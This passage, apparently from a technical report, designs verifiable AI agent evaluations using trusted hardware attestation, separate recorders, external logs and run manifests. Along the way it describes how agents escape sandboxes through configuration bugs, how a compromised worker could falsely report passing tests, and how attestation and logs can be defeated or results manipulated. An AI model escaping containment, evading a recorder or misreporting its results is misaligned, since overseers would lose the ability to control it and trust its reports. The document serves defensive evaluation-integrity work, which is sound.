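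AWS's Nitro reports already include this information, because AWS signs them itself. In every case the outsider has to trust the hosting company. Rezabek and colleagues openly accept this, arguing that a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose far more than it gained.

### Several makers' hardware

An evaluator can also run the same test on hardware from several makers, so that a forger has to defeat every maker's hardware. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues for this approach for scientific results, because proofs from AMD's chips would still be valid if someone compromised Intel's supply chain.

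Schnabl and colleagues say that the extra integrity reduces secrecy, because every platform holds a copy of the model and the test data, so "a single broken TEE can leak the sensitive data."

Suppose each platform has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of the others. If the outsider accepts a result only when all the platforms agree, a forger has to break every one, while a thief needs only one:

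| Number of platforms | Chance that a forger can fake the result | Chance that a thief can get the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The middle column is too optimistic if one organisation owns all the machines. TEE.fail works on both Intel and AMD, so an owner who can defeat one can probably defeat the other. The machines should therefore have different owners as well as different makers. An evaluator with secret test questions could limit their exposure by repeating only a public subset of the test on the extra platforms.

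Agreement between platforms is also hard to judge because language models' outputs are usually partly random. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three processor set-ups, using 500 questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, and got scores of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attribute the small differences to random sampling. If honest runs can differ by four percentage points, a forger could add two points to a score without causing a visible disagreement. Fixing the random choices in advance would help with simple questions. In a long agent task, one early difference can change everything after it, so it may be more practical to run the task once and repeat only the scoring on a second maker's hardware. That would check the scorer but leave the transcript dependent on one platform.

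### Software taken over after loading

A report describes what the worker loaded, but someone may take control of the worker afterwards. In the earlier toy example, the register held 97 after the worker booted and 18 after the worker added its marker and started the agent. If the agent then exploits a kernel bug to change the recorder in memory, the register still holds 18. A checker who asks for a new report will get one with a fresh, genuine signature, but its description of the worker will be out of date.

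The host may be able to do this too. *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw, reported by researchers at Germany's CISPA centre, that let someone in control of the host run code inside a protected virtual machine. The researchers also recovered an RSA-2048 private key, a common type, from a single faulty signature. If a recorder signed transcripts with such a key, a host that recovered it could sign transcripts of its own. AMD released updates for its main server processors in 2025. Where integrity matters most, the researchers advise temporarily turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. The host could also use Fabricked to switch a virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, without the machine detecting the change.

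Repeated attestation can catch some takeovers. A restart into different software changes the register, so a checker who requests an attestation every ten minutes would notice. Runtime measurement can catch more, because the kernel hashes each new component before loading it and extends the register with the hash. If an intruder loads a kernel module with a measurement of 25, the toy register goes from 18 to 83, and the intruder cannot set it back.

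Code is measured when it is loaded, so the measurements miss an intruder who changes code already in memory. An intruder who controls the kernel can also stop it from taking measurements. A clean series of reports is therefore evidence against a takeover but doesn't rule one out.

Intel TDX and Arm CCA have registers that software can extend while it runs, but Rezabek and colleagues note that AMD SEV-SNP has only a measurement taken at launch. An AMD worker therefore needs an addition, such as a software TPM inside the virtual machine, to record the marker that separates reports made before the agent started from those made later.

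More measurement is probably less useful here than limiting what a takeover can affect. In the sandbox that Abdollahi and colleagues designed, an agent that takes over its own virtual machine still does not control the recorder, which runs in another. If the recorder is also compromised, entries already anchored externally survive, but later ones have no guarantee. Starting a new worker for each task also prevents a takeover in one task from affecting the next. Schnabl and colleagues similarly start each user session in a fresh enclave with cleared memory and no permanent storage, although their aim was to stop prompts from leaking between sessions.

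### Genuine software with a fault

The worker can run exactly the software the evaluator published and still fail to contain the agent. Suppose the settings should let the agent reach only one site, for downloading software packages, but a typo opens the whole internet and the agent finds the answers there. The attestation is still valid because the worker's hash of the settings file matches the reference value, which the evaluator computed from the same faulty file.

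Faults like this are probably more common than stolen keys. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents used configuration mistakes and ordinary bugs to escape from containers and virtual machines.

A valid attestation can also mislead because something was never measured. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the kernel runs. The BadAML attack uses these programs to read and change protected memory, and the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on AMD hardware. Intel's start-up firmware can measure the tables, but according to the Ritual employee's post, Google published no signed reference values for them. Someone who checked only the published firmware would miss the problem. Outsiders should therefore ask which inputs the host supplies and whether the report covers each one.

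The best reply is for someone independent to read the code and settings and try to break out of the sandbox before the evaluation. Attestation then links the worker that ran the evaluation to the one the tester attacked. If someone finds a serious bug in June, the measurements also identify which of the spring's evaluations ran the faulty version, whereas a record that only names the sandbox product might not. Schnabl and colleagues similarly note that measuring the software image lets people withdraw trust from versions that turn out to be vulnerable. The measurements don't show whether an agent used the bug. For that, the outsider has to study the transcript, which may be incomplete if the agent escaped.

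### Old reports and relayed reports

A fresh challenge from the checker prevents an evaluator from presenting an old report as new. Schnabl and colleagues omit protection against such replays from their published protocols, though they say real systems need it.

If the worker makes a new signing key for each run, nobody can attach an old report to a new transcript. The evaluator could still present an old report with an old transcript, so the report also needs an unpredictable value from the time of the test. A key that outlives a restart needs more care because the software may have changed. Abdollahi and colleagues' recorder uses one key across restarts, so they put an identifier for the current boot in the report and in every log entry. If a forger copies a genuine report to the start of a false log, either the key or the boot identifier won't match.

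A machine can pass a checker's challenge by relaying it to another machine. The checker sends a random number to the machine it is connected to, which forwards the number to a genuine worker elsewhere and passes back the answer. The report is fresh and properly signed, but it describes the other machine. Channel binding is meant to prevent this by putting a fingerprint of the connection, or of the key that protects it, into the report. The checker then accepts the report only if the fingerprint matches the connection in use.

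SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of binding an attestation report to a connection and found that none prevented relays. A client could therefore check a legitimate server and then send encrypted data to a malicious one. The affected systems include one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

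A relay poses the greatest danger to a model developer that sends its weights to a worker, because it could deliver them to the wrong machine. An outsider who checks a signed transcript weeks later faces less risk, since no live connection is involved and the transcript's signature has to match the key in the attestation report. A relay could still mislead the outsider about which machine did the work. Intel's TDX reports carry an identifier unique to each processor, so an evaluator could disclose its processors' identifiers before the test for outsiders to compare with those in the reports. Evidence of location would then help show that those processors were not in the evaluator's own building.

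### What an outsider can still infer

| Case | What the record still supports | What it no longer supports |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation key may have leaked | The record existed by the date of any outside timestamp. If separately owned hardware from another maker gave the same result, that evidence stands | Which software ran, or whether the test ran at all, if this report is the only evidence |
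| Someone took over the worker after it loaded | Which software started the run, and what the recorder had sent to an outside log before the takeover | Anything the recorder wrote after the takeover. If nobody knows when that was, only entries from before the agent started are safe from the agent |
| The software was genuine but faulty | Exactly which measured software and settings ran, so that outsiders can look up faults found later | That the sandbox contained the agent, or that the transcript captured everything it did |
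| The report is old | That a worker with this software ran at some time, and that it signed the transcript if the key matches | That the run took place when the evaluator says it did |
| The report came from another machine | That a genuine worker with this software exists somewhere, and that it signed the transcript if the key matches | Where that worker was, who controlled it, and whether secrets sent over the connection reached it |

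## How are worker, log and storage joined into one checkable record?

A valid attestation report can belong to a different run, and a locked file can hold a transcript from an unknown recorder. To rule this out, an evaluator has to link the pieces of evidence with hashes, so that nobody can replace one without causing a hash mismatch.

The design below draws on several systems, none of which has all of its parts. Abdollahi and colleagues' sandbox, Airlock, has a separate recorder and an outside ledger but no list of planned runs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that signs, timestamps, logs and locks records of agent runs but has no hardware attestation. Schnabl and colleagues attest the scoring code but publish a single total for each audit.

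### A test with 500 tasks

Suppose a third-party evaluator tests a developer's coding agent on 500 tasks, once each. It rents machines from a cloud company that has no stake in the result. The agent passes 205 tasks, or 41%. The test has eight steps:

1. The evaluator writes a run manifest, which lists the planned runs and their settings, and publishes its hash in a log that another organisation runs.
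2. For each task, the evaluator starts a fresh worker and a separate recorder, each in its own protected virtual machine. Both produce attestation reports.
3. The agent works inside the worker, and everything that enters or leaves the worker passes through the recorder.
4. The recorder numbers and signs each event.
5. Every two seconds, the recorder sends a hash of the latest batch of events to the outside log.
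6. At the end of the run, the recorder saves the full transcript and the agent's files under a retention lock, and logs their hashes.
7. An attested scoring machine checks the files against those hashes and scores them.
8. The evaluator publishes the 41% together with the manifest, the reports, the signatures and the log's proofs.

### The run manifest

The manifest should cover everything the evaluator could later adjust to change the result, including the task files, model version, prompts, tools, time limits, scoring code, reference values for the worker and recorder, and the rule for turning 500 scores into one figure. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI research agents, adds the stopping rules and the statistical analysis.

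Publishing only the hash lets the evaluator keep its tasks secret until the test is over. But if the evaluator published the hash of a random seed between one and a million, the developer could find the seed by hashing every number in that range. Adding a long random number, called a salt, to a short secret before hashing prevents this. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run experiments in a simulated greenhouse, used salted hashes for its secret seeds.

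Software can enforce the manifest. SlowLab's program would start only if the hashes of 167 files matched the locked values, and it also checked the prompts and the identities of the models and their providers. An audit found one record for each of the 480 experimental campaigns and 2,880 evaluations in the plan. SlowLab also kept the records of seven attempts that failed because of dropped connections, and disclosed that one campaign needed more retries than the plan allowed.

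The manifest also needs a rule for interrupted tests. Otherwise, an evaluator could rerun the tasks that went badly and substitute the successful results. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, allows additions to a run only if the hash of the plan is unchanged and forbids replacing a single task in a finished run. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) let an interrupted run resume only if its log matched the beginning of the frozen plan.

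A locked plan can still contain mistakes. SlowLab's software put data fields into a standard order, but part of its code relied on a different order. This weakened the conventional optimiser that SlowLab compared with three language models. After a correction and a partial rerun under a new lock, the optimiser's lead was statistically significant over all three models instead of two. The paper reports both sets of results. An evaluator that finds such an error should also report both, and log a second manifest that refers to the first.

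The date of the manifest must come from someone other than the evaluator. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the hash of its plan, but only a private repository records when the plan was frozen. Readers can use the hash to check a copy of the plan, but not to establish that the plan came before the results. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) did better by depositing its protocol in advance, with snapshots in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. The study then departed from that protocol by evaluating models as they finished training instead of waiting for all sixty. The paper discloses this, but readers could have seen it for themselves if each score had gone straight into an outside log.

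In the 500-task test, the outside log adds the manifest's hash and publishes a new root, R0. Each recorder then requests its attestation report with the nonce

nonce = H(R0 || run identity)

where the run identity might be "task 137, attempt 1". R0 also depends on other people's entries, so the evaluator could not have predicted it. A report with this nonce must therefore be later than the manifest. Because the nonce includes the run identity, the evaluator also cannot use the report from task 137 for task 138.

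### Why the recorder sits outside the worker

If the recorder runs inside the worker, an agent that takes control of the machine can sign harmless commands in place of the ones it actually ran, and the attestation report remains valid. If the agent takes control just before event 90, events 1 to 89 are genuine, but an outsider cannot tell that the genuine part stops there. Attesting such a worker therefore proves little about what happened after the agent started.

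Airlock runs its recorder in a second protected virtual machine, and the processor's firmware controls the connection between that machine and the worker's. Each machine has a policy that identifies the other by the hash of its initial contents. The firmware connects them only if the policies agree, and it prevents the worker from sharing memory with the host. The worker can reach the outside only through a network socket and a file system, both operated by the recorder's machine. An agent that controls the whole worker can send any request, but the request still goes through the recorder's machine, and the agent cannot access the log.

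Airlock also keeps real passwords and access keys out of the worker. The agent gets fake ones, and the second machine replaces them with the real ones in requests that the user's policy allows. If the agent found another route to the network, it would have no working credentials.

The recorder captures only what crosses the boundary. Airlock does not trace computations inside the worker, and its ledger keeps the destination of each connection but not the contents, which an evaluation also needs. One solution is to run the program that passes messages between the model and its tools on the recorder's side, so that the recorder receives every tool call before the worker carries it out. A compromised worker could still return a false result, such as "all tests passed", and the recorder would correctly log that the worker returned it. The scorer should therefore run its own tests rather than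 rely on the worker's results.

The agent can also attack the recorder, which has to process whatever the agent sends. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the recorder handles hostile input correctly, which is another reason to keep it small.

Airlock relies on modified Arm firmware. On Intel or AMD hardware, an evaluator could put the recorder in a second protected virtual machine and encrypt the traffic between the two machines. But the evaluator would probably have to trust the host not to give the worker another network connection.

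### From event to locked file

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format for signed agent transcripts, which was an early internet draft in February 2026. It has separate entry types for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, and each entry can refer to the one it answers. In a format like this, the record of task 137 might look as follows:

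| Event | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | system event | run identity, hash of the manifest, both attestation reports |
| 2 | user message | the task |
| 3 | tool call | list the project's files |
| 4 | tool result | 14 file names, in answer to event 3 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 212 | system event | end of run, 212 events in total, hashes of the agent's files |

A gap in the numbers or a missing closing event shows that the record is incomplete. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* also logged each network call before and after it happened, so a crash during a call would leave a request without an answer.

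Airlock's recorder groups events into batches and sends one ledger entry per batch. The entry contains the range of event numbers, the root of a Merkle tree over the batch, the latest link of the hash chain, an identifier for the current boot, as many of the events as fit into 8 KiB, and the number left out. An evaluator with secret tasks should send only hashes if its log is public. When nothing is happening, the recorder sends a "heartbeat" entry every ten seconds, so that a checker can distinguish an idle agent from a recorder that has stopped.

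With a batch every two seconds, a 20-minute run produces up to 600 log entries and the whole test up to 300,000. An inclusion proof for a log that size needs at most 19 hashes. The log does not have to be specific to AI. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a general service that checks signed statements against a policy, records them and returns receipts. The IETF has since published the design as RFC 9943, and the draft transcript format is meant to work with it.

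The full files go into write-once storage. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audits finished runs for reward hacking, and its list of what to keep is a good starting point: the benchmark's specification, the trajectory of messages and actions, the files the agent submitted, and the score record with the grader's output. Exact pointers into the raw logs let another reader trace each finding back to its evidence.

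The recorder uploads these files in compliance mode, preferably to an account that the evaluator does not control, and logs each file's hash and version identifier. Seyedkazemi Ardebili treats the stored files as the authoritative record and the search databases as indexes that the operator can rebuild from those files.

### The interval before anchoring

Until an event's hash reaches the outside log, someone may still be able to change or delete the event. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) calls the delay between an event and its entry in a machine's own log the "tamper window". Many loggers put events in a queue and write them to disk a moment later. An intruder who takes over the machine before then can edit the queue and erase the traces of the break-in. Zhao and colleagues close this window by computing an authentication code for each event before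 the machine continues.

A separate recorder makes this attack much harder because the agent cannot reach the recorder's queue. An attacker who takes over the recorder can still change any events not yet anchored in the outside log, which in Airlock are those from the last few seconds.

Crashing the recorder is easier. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes how attackers can crash a system so that they can alter its recent log entries unnoticed. In the 500-task test, the host's administrators cannot edit the recorder's memory, but they can switch the recorder off. Doing so would destroy about two seconds of events and look like an ordinary power failure. The heartbeats would at least show roughly when the recorder stopped.

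The recorder can make the agent wait until each event is in the log, or let it carry on. Airlock does both, depending on the event. A new encrypted web (HTTPS) connection waits until its record is in the ledger, because nobody can undo the connection afterwards. The wait averages about a quarter of a second. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and look-ups of internet addresses do not wait, so these are the records that someone who took over the recorder could erase.

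Seyedkazemi Ardebili instead requires that recording never stall the agent. If the system cannot reach its collector or runs out of local space, it drops or summarises events under a stated policy, which leaves a partial record. That is reasonable for a company whose agent serves customers, but an evaluator can usually wait. Zhao and colleagues found that other loggers lost 31% to 98% of their data in heavy-load tests, and an agent could presumably create such a load on purpose. If the agent has to wait for events to be recorded, flooding the recorder only slows the agent down.

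Waiting for the outside log means that a log failure stops the test and that delays use up time on tasks with a deadline. The manifest should specify whether the clock stops during a wait and what happens if the log is unavailable.

Waiting for the log is most valuable at the end of the run, before scoring. If the scoring machine accepts only files whose hashes are already in the outside log, nobody can learn the score while the record can still be changed. A storage lock alone doesn't stop someone from seeing the score and changing the record before it is locked.

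### Scoring and publishing

The scoring machine hashes the scoring code and the test answers and compares them with the manifest. It then fetches the agent's files, checks them against the log and runs the tests. Its attestation report ties the score to the hashes of the files and the scorer.

Schnabl and colleagues run the test code in a sandbox inside the protected machine, so that malicious code cannot interfere with the rest of the system or invalidate earlier measurements. This is especially important for coding tasks, where the scorer has to run programs the agent wrote. Each task should have a fresh sandbox.

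The evaluator should publish all 500 scores, since outsiders cannot check a total or notice a missing run without them. Current tools can fall well short of making results checkable. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a common format for agent evaluations and acknowledges that its reports are unsigned files that anyone who handles them could edit. Its developers plan to add signatures and hashes of the manifest, the agent version and the model identifiers.

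### The outsider's checks

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists five checks for a single attested evaluation. They cover the report's signature, the measurement, the hashes of the output and the input, and the timestamp. A test with many runs also needs checks for missing runs and extra attempts. For the 500-task test, the outsider would make eight checks, in this order:

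| | What the outsider checks | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manifest matches the hash in the log, and R0 covers it | the manifest, its inclusion proof, R0 with the witnesses' signatures, the public keys of the log and witnesses |
| 2 | Genuine hardware loaded the expected worker and recorder for this run | both attestation reports and their event logs, the chip maker's root certificate and list of revoked keys, the reference values, R0 and the run identity |
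| 3 | The attested recorder signed every event | the transcript, the recorder's public key, its attestation report |
| 4 | No event is missing or altered | the transcript, the batch entries in the log, inclusion and consistency proofs |
| 5 | Every planned run has a record, and the retry rule covers every extra attempt | the manifest, all log entries for this evaluation |
| 6 | The store still holds the files that the recorder saved, under a lock | the version identifiers, permission to read the files and their lock settings, the hashes in the log |
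| 7 | The planned scorer produced each score from those files | the scoring machine's report and reference values, the hashes of the scorer and files |
| 8 | The published figure follows from the scores | the 500 scores, the rule in the manifest |

The outsider should not take all of these inputs from the evaluator, which could supply a false root certificate, log public key and reference values that match a false record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili likewise assumes that the checker gets its trusted keys from outside the files being checked. For check 5, the outsider should search the log directly, because an evaluator that wants to hide a run will leave that run's entries out of the bundle.

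### Six alterations

Each of the following alterations fails at least one check in its simplest form, but most have a subtler version that passes all eight:

| Alteration | Check that catches it | Version that no check catches |
|---|---|---|
| An employee edits a tool call in a saved transcript | 3, because the employee does not have the recorder's key, and 4, because the batch no longer matches the log | The worker sends the recorder a false tool result during the run |
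| The evaluator deletes failed runs | 5, because the manifest lists them | The evaluator deletes failed rehearsals that it never declared |
| The evaluator swaps in a more lenient scorer | 7, because the scorer's hash differs from the one in the manifest | The manifest names the lenient scorer from the start |
| The evaluator passes off a successful run from March as one from June | 2, because the March report has a different nonce | None, unless someone can forge attestation reports |
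| The log's operator rewrites old entries for the evaluator | 4, because no consistency proof connects the old root to the new log | Enough dishonest witnesses sign the new log, and the outsider has no earlier root to compare |
| The evaluator invents a run | 2 and 3, because it has no attested key to sign the transcript with | The evaluator signs with a key whose report it forged, or carries out a real run with a different model |

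Deleting 40 failed runs would raise the score from 41% (205 out of 500) to 44.6% (205 out of 460). Check 5 would detect this immediately, so a careful cheat would instead make failing runs crash and then repeat them. If 50 runs that were going to fail were repeated, each with a 20% chance of success, the evaluator would report ten more passes on average, for a score of 43%. The developer is well placed to cause such crashes because it serves the model, can often tell how a run is going and can drop the connection.

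The outsider would find 50 extra attempts in the log but would have to judge whether the crashes were genuine. A strict retry limit in the manifest makes this easier, especially if a run counts as failed once it has used up its retries. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* takes a stricter approach, in which every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for statistical error, even if it never finishes.

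Invented runs are the hardest to rule out. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that in NovaFabric, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. In the 500-task design, only the attested recorder holds its signing key, so the evaluator's staff cannot do this without compromising the hardware or the recorder. But the developer can still answer with a stronger model than the one in the manifest and pass all eight checks, unless it also attests the machines that run the model.

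### Removing one part at a time

Without the lock, all six alterations still fail a check, because the lock prevents changes and isn't used to detect them. However, the evaluator could then destroy the transcripts, and check 6 would reveal the loss but couldn't restore them.

Without the outside log, the deleted runs, the swapped scorer and the replayed run can all pass. The evaluator can wait for the results and then write a manifest that lists 460 tasks and names the lenient scorer. It can also choose the nonces itself, so a report from March can fit a manifest dated June. Any log of runs would be the evaluator's own, so the evaluator could rewrite it to leave out whole runs. The edited tool call would still fail check 3. Locking the manifest in another company's storage before the test would restore some protection, because the provider's upload date would be evidence of when the manifest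 existed.

Without attestation, the invented run passes the outsider's checks because the evaluator controls the recorder's key. The evaluator can write 500 transcripts by hand, sign them, send the batches to the log at plausible times and lock the files. It can also edit a real tool call undetected if it does so before anchoring the batch. A swapped scorer also goes undetected unless the outsider can obtain the agent's files and run the planned scorer on them.

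Without the manifest, the deleted runs go undetected even though their entries are still in the log. The evaluator can call the 40 failed runs a pilot, and outsiders have no earlier plan to show that those runs should have counted. The evaluator can also choose the scorer after seeing the results, and attestation will only confirm that the chosen scorer ran.

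## What has been built, and what does it cost?

No published system appears to combine every part of the 500-task design, but researchers have built and measured large parts of it. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built Attestable Audits, which ties a benchmark score to a particular model. In 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft built Airlock, which ties a log of an agent's actions to an attested recorder. Government institutes and AI developers have also tried running evaluations inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), mainly to keep their secrets from each other.

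### Attestable Audits

This design suits a developer that will not share its model's weights and an auditor that will not share its test questions. Each encrypts its files and sends them to a TEE on a third party's machine. There are three protocols:

1. In the preparation protocol, which is optional, the developer loads its full model. The TEE makes a compressed version, hashes both models, and publishes an attestation report containing the two hashes. Anyone who trusts the TEE can then accept the second hash as that of a compressed copy of the first model.
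2. In the audit protocol, the developer loads the compressed model, and the auditor loads the test code and dataset. The TEE runs the test and publishes a single total, R, along with an attestation report.
3. In the inference protocol, a new TEE fetches the earlier reports from a transparency log and loads the developer's model only if its hash matches. A user who sends a prompt gets back the answer and a report covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R.

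The third protocol addresses the problem that, with most evaluation records, a developer can submit one model for testing and sell another. A user who received a harmful answer could show a regulator a signed record linking that answer to the audited model. But the developer would have to serve its users from TEEs, which is a much bigger commitment than running one test in them.

Schnabl and colleagues say that the report in their second protocol binds the model, test code and dataset to the result R, but their pseudocode requests a report on only the hashes of the model and the test material, and publishes R separately. If the pseudocode is meant literally, the report would prove that the TEE loaded this model and this test, but not what the score was. Someone who intercepted the traffic could change a score of 51% to 61%, and the report would still verify.

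Including R in the request for the report, as the third protocol does, would fix this. The pseudocode contains other errors, such as using the developer's ciphertext to recover the auditor's key, so this may be a drafting error that is not in the prototype. An outsider should still check that a report covers the score.

Even a correct report would leave a question about the score, because the audit tests the compressed model but users may receive answers from the full one. The preparation report shows where the compressed model came from, but it doesn't show that the two behave alike. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly in the enclave and an uncompressed version on a GPU answered 58.9%, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

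Second, the 51.4% figure counts as wrong any answer that the scorer could not read. Leaving those answers out raises it to 57.4%. The test code determines which figure the TEE publishes, and under this design the auditor shows that code only to the regulator. Other readers get only the code's hash and cannot tell from it which rule the code applies.

### What the 2025 prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which meant running the model on ordinary processors. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. It received 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising articles, and toxic replies in chat. For comparison, the researchers repeated the test on two unprotected processor set-ups and on a GPU. Speeds are in tokens, the words or parts of words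 that a model processes:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of unprotected cores. It cost about twice as much because AWS customers have to rent a larger machine and give part of it to the enclave. Most of the remaining difference comes from not using a GPU.

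According to the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the unprotected processor ($2.61 against $0.12).

At these speeds, the enclave would be far too slow for testing agents. A run of 50,000 tokens would take about seven and a half hours, compared with about four minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Later measurements of such GPUs show much lower overhead than that, so the 2025 figures are mostly out of date.

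The timings also omit some set-up work, including copying the model into the enclave, which took up to two minutes. That delay hardly matters for a long benchmark but would add up if an evaluator started a fresh enclave for every task.

### The cost of a confidential GPU

Published overheads for confidential GPUs range from about 1% to about 40%, and most of the variation comes from the workload and the software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput (work done per second) on Nvidia's H100. The loss shrank with more requests per batch and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

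Individual users may notice a larger delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests took about 21% longer with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 27–30% longer with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Throughput matters more than latency to an evaluator that runs hundreds of tasks in parallel. But if the tasks have time limits, slower replies leave the agent with fewer steps, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to its ability. The run manifest should therefore state whether confidential mode was on, and evaluators should be careful when comparing scores from confidential mode with scores from unprotected machines.

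*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what causes the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without confidential computing on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. With it on, well-tuned set-ups lost about 1–3% of their throughput, and poorly configured ones lost 30–40%.

The GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed with or without protection. The extra time comes from encrypting each command the processor sends to the GPU. A command took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one package, protection added 4%.

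Models that span several GPUs have a second overhead, because the GPUs also encrypt their traffic with each other. This overhead was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Better packaging of commands does not remove it, but using only as many GPUs as the model needs keeps it down.

The authors work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, as does Nvidia, whose own benchmark also gave low ones. The low figures also come from workloads where the model writes at length. Asad and Grunseid found high penalties when inputs were long and outputs short. Multiple-choice benchmarks tend to follow this pattern, since the model reads a question and replies with a single letter, so their penalties may be higher than the low figures suggest.

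The study did not measure how long it takes to start or attest a protected virtual machine. An evaluator that follows the sensible practice of using a fresh worker for each task would repeat both steps hundreds of times.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* argued that confidential evaluations had to become significantly more efficient to be viable for frontier models. The later measurements suggest that speed is no longer the main obstacle for a model that fits on eight GPUs. They provide little evidence about larger models, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single host and did not include traffic between machines.

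### Airlock

Airlock protects the log of what the agent does, by keeping the recorder in its own protected virtual machine. The attestation report for that machine lets a checker confirm four things:

- which software the recorder's machine loaded
- which software the agent's machine started with
- that only these two machines can use the memory they share
- that the agent's machine cannot share memory with the host

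The last two are easy to overlook, but without them the agent could bypass a genuine recorder by using another route to the outside.

The recorder anchors its hash-chained records in Azure Confidential Ledger. The ledger accepts entries only from the holder of a registered key, but a key does not identify the software that uses it. The recorder therefore makes its attestation report the first record in the chain, and the report contains the hash of the key's certificate. A checker can use that hash to identify the key and confirm that it was used to write the ledger's entries. The chain also includes the hash of every access policy the recorder loaded, so the checker can tell which rules applied when the recorder allowed or refused a request.

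Abdollahi and colleagues timed 12 agent tasks, with six runs of each in every set-up. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet.

| Set-up | Mean time per task |
|---|---|
| Agent and controls in one virtual machine | 85.7 seconds |
| Airlock without the ledger | 91.4 seconds |
| Airlock with the ledger | 95.0 seconds |

The full system added 9.3 seconds per task, or about 11%. Over 500 tasks, that would be about 78 minutes of machine time, and less elapsed time if tasks ran in parallel.

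The total slowdown is small partly because model calls took over 70% of each run, and Airlock does not slow the model. Work on the machine took 28% longer per step. The totals are also noisy because an agent can take different steps each time it runs. The disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner under Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps.

Nearly all of the delay from the ledger comes from new HTTPS connections, each of which waited an average of 259 milliseconds for it. A task opened 14.6 such connections on average, for a total delay of 3.8 seconds. File accesses do not wait for the ledger, and recording them added only 0.07 seconds per task. Most of the connections were for model calls, so an evaluator could probably reduce the delay by keeping one connection to the model open.

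The measurements come from a development board that emulates the hardware protections of Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) in software, because no commercial processor with CCA was available. The timings are therefore approximate, and an attestation report from the board would give an outsider no hardware guarantee. Versions for AMD and Intel processors, which evaluators can already rent, remain future work and would need the two companies' cooperation.

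Two gaps in the experiment matter particularly for evaluations. The model ran on OpenAI's machines, so the ledger can record a connection to OpenAI but cannot show which model answered. The researchers also did not check whether the agents completed their tasks correctly, so the experiment does not show whether the added delays affect scores.

### Pilots between evaluators and developers

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, software that lets organisations compute on one another's data without seeing it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial with staff from UK AISI and the AI developer Anthropic. The trial used public stand-ins for the secret files: GPT-2, a small, old language model, and five rows from a biology dataset. The TEE was a Microsoft Azure machine with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

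A researcher first wrote the evaluation code using invented versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code before the real files went to the TEE over an encrypted channel. Secrecy depends on this review, because a program that printed the weights or the questions as its "result" would reveal them despite the TEE.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, reviewing and agreeing on the code. The 28 minutes exclude preparation, when each organisation had to set up servers and change its firewall rules. Real evaluation code would presumably take longer to review than code for a five-row demonstration. Participants found the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and some wanted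 an equivalent of the padlock icon in a web browser.

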